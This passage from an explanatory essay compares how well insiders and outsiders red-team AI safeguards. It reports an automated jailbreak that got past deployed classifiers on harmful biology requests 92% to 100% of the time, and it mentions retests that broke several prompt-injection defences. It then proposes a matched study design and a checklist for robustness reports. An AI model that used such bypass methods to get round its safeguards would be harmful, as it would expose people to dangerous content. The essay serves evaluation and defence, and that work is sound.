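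The 2025 retest by Nasr and colleagues also left out CaMeL and two similar defences, Tool Filter and IPIGuard, which its attacks would probably have failed to break. If it had included all three and broken none of them, the result would have been twelve defences broken out of fifteen, so the twelve breaks can't be used to estimate what share of all defences would survive.

### One method used by outsiders and then by insiders

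In an unusual test in Anthropic's study of the jailbreak tax, insiders used an outsider's method. Zhu and colleagues ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated attack, on Anthropic's deployed classifiers, then checked the results with the latest version of the classifier. On 25 harmful biology requests, the attack got past the latest version 92% to 100% of the time, depending on which of three Claude models answered. It reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%.

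Anthropic had reported a few months earlier that red teamers had found no universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers++, but Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they attacked the same version. They also tested only the classifier, so the result doesn't show whether Anthropic would have noticed and banned a customer who tried the attack.

Still, Anthropic's staff could break their company's safeguard once they had the method. They had probably lacked the idea, or the months of work UK AISI put into developing it, rather than the will to succeed. It is easier to give an internal team a missing idea than to make it independent, because an outsider can publish or share a method and the team can then run it on every new version.

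Better tools or more persistence could also explain much of the gap seen when StruQ and Circuit Breakers were broken.

### A matched study

None of the tests described so far gave insiders and outsiders the same budget, access and target, and published studies that do are hard to find. Feffer and colleagues ran the most closely controlled of these experiments, but they varied the instructions rather than who wrote the attacks, and they used no human attackers.

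A matched study could randomly divide people with similar experience into two teams, each of which builds a safeguard for the same model. The organisers then freeze both safeguards, give everyone both full designs, and have each team attack its own safeguard and the other team's for the same number of hours. Half of each team should start with their own team's safeguard and half with the other team's, in case people improve with practice.

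Suppose the teams find these numbers of flaws:

| Attackers | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 4 | 7 |
| Team B | 10 | 9 |

Someone who looked only at safeguard A would see that outsiders found six more flaws than its builders. Someone who looked only at safeguard B would see that outsiders found two fewer. Team B is simply better at attacking. To remove the effect of skill, add the two outside results, subtract the two inside results and divide by two:

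((7 + 10) − (4 + 9)) / 2 = 2

On average, then, attacking someone else's safeguard instead of their own led teams to find two more flaws. This assumes that a team's skill adds the same number of flaws on either safeguard, and a real study would need many pairs of teams to tell such a small difference from chance. A third group could also attack both safeguards without the design documents, to measure separately how much knowing the design helps.

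The scorers should judge the attacks and group them by technique before learning who wrote them. They should apply a rule that the organisers fixed in advance and run each attack several times to allow for chance. They should then count how many techniques only the builders found, how many only the outsiders found, and how many both found. Techniques that only outsiders find, on both safeguards and in many pairs of teams, would be much better evidence of blind spots than outsiders finding more flaws in total.

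Such a study could not use universal jailbreaks as its main measure because they are too rare. At the demo's rate of 1 in 339 participants, two groups of 100 people would find an average of about 0.6 in total. The organisers would have to count lesser successes, such as the number of forbidden questions answered. The study would also be expensive, though a developer could run a smaller version with two internal teams that already work on different safeguards.

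### What a robustness report should state

Until someone runs a matched study, readers have to judge author overlap from what developers disclose. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers define success explicitly, compare attacks using equal numbers of answers, validate their graders and show how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. Feffer and colleagues also recommend reporting details such as testers' instructions, expertise, time limits and payment. To judge overlap, readers would also need to know where the attacks came from and whether and how the safeguard changed between tests.

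| Information to report | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the attacks, who paid them and whether they worked on the safeguard | Overlap between people |
| Whether the same prompts, techniques or AI models also supplied training data or set thresholds | Overlap between data or models |
| Instructions, excluded harms and rules for payment | Which attacks testers had a reason to try |
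| Access, design documents and whether the developer turned off account bans | How much the testers knew, and which protections they faced |
| Number of people, hours and attempts, and whether testers could revise a failed attack | Effort |
| Version of the safeguard in each test, and any repairs between tests | Whether two results describe the same system |
| Success rule, who or what applied it, and its error rate against people's judgements | Whether the score is accurate |
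| Success per attempt and per scenario, and how the second rises with more attempts | What a persistent attacker could achieve |
| Flaws found by each group alone and by both, with the rule for grouping them | How far the groups' searches overlapped |
| Tests that found nothing or that the developer stopped early | Selection |

Feffer and colleagues call an attack success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable". Their data suggest a milder conclusion, since most of the differences they measured were between two and seven points. Failing to report the testers' effort can hide a larger difference, as the 53-point rise for MELON shows. A developer with room for only a few details should first report the hours spent, the number of attempts and whether testers could revise their attacks.

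Almost none of this would help an attacker. The exact instructions or design documents might, and for those Feffer and colleagues suggest describing the main features instead of giving the text. An attacker couldn't learn how to exploit the flaws from the number that each group found and no other group did. A developer that logs who reported each flaw already has most of the data for that count, although someone would still have to decide which reports describe the same flaw.
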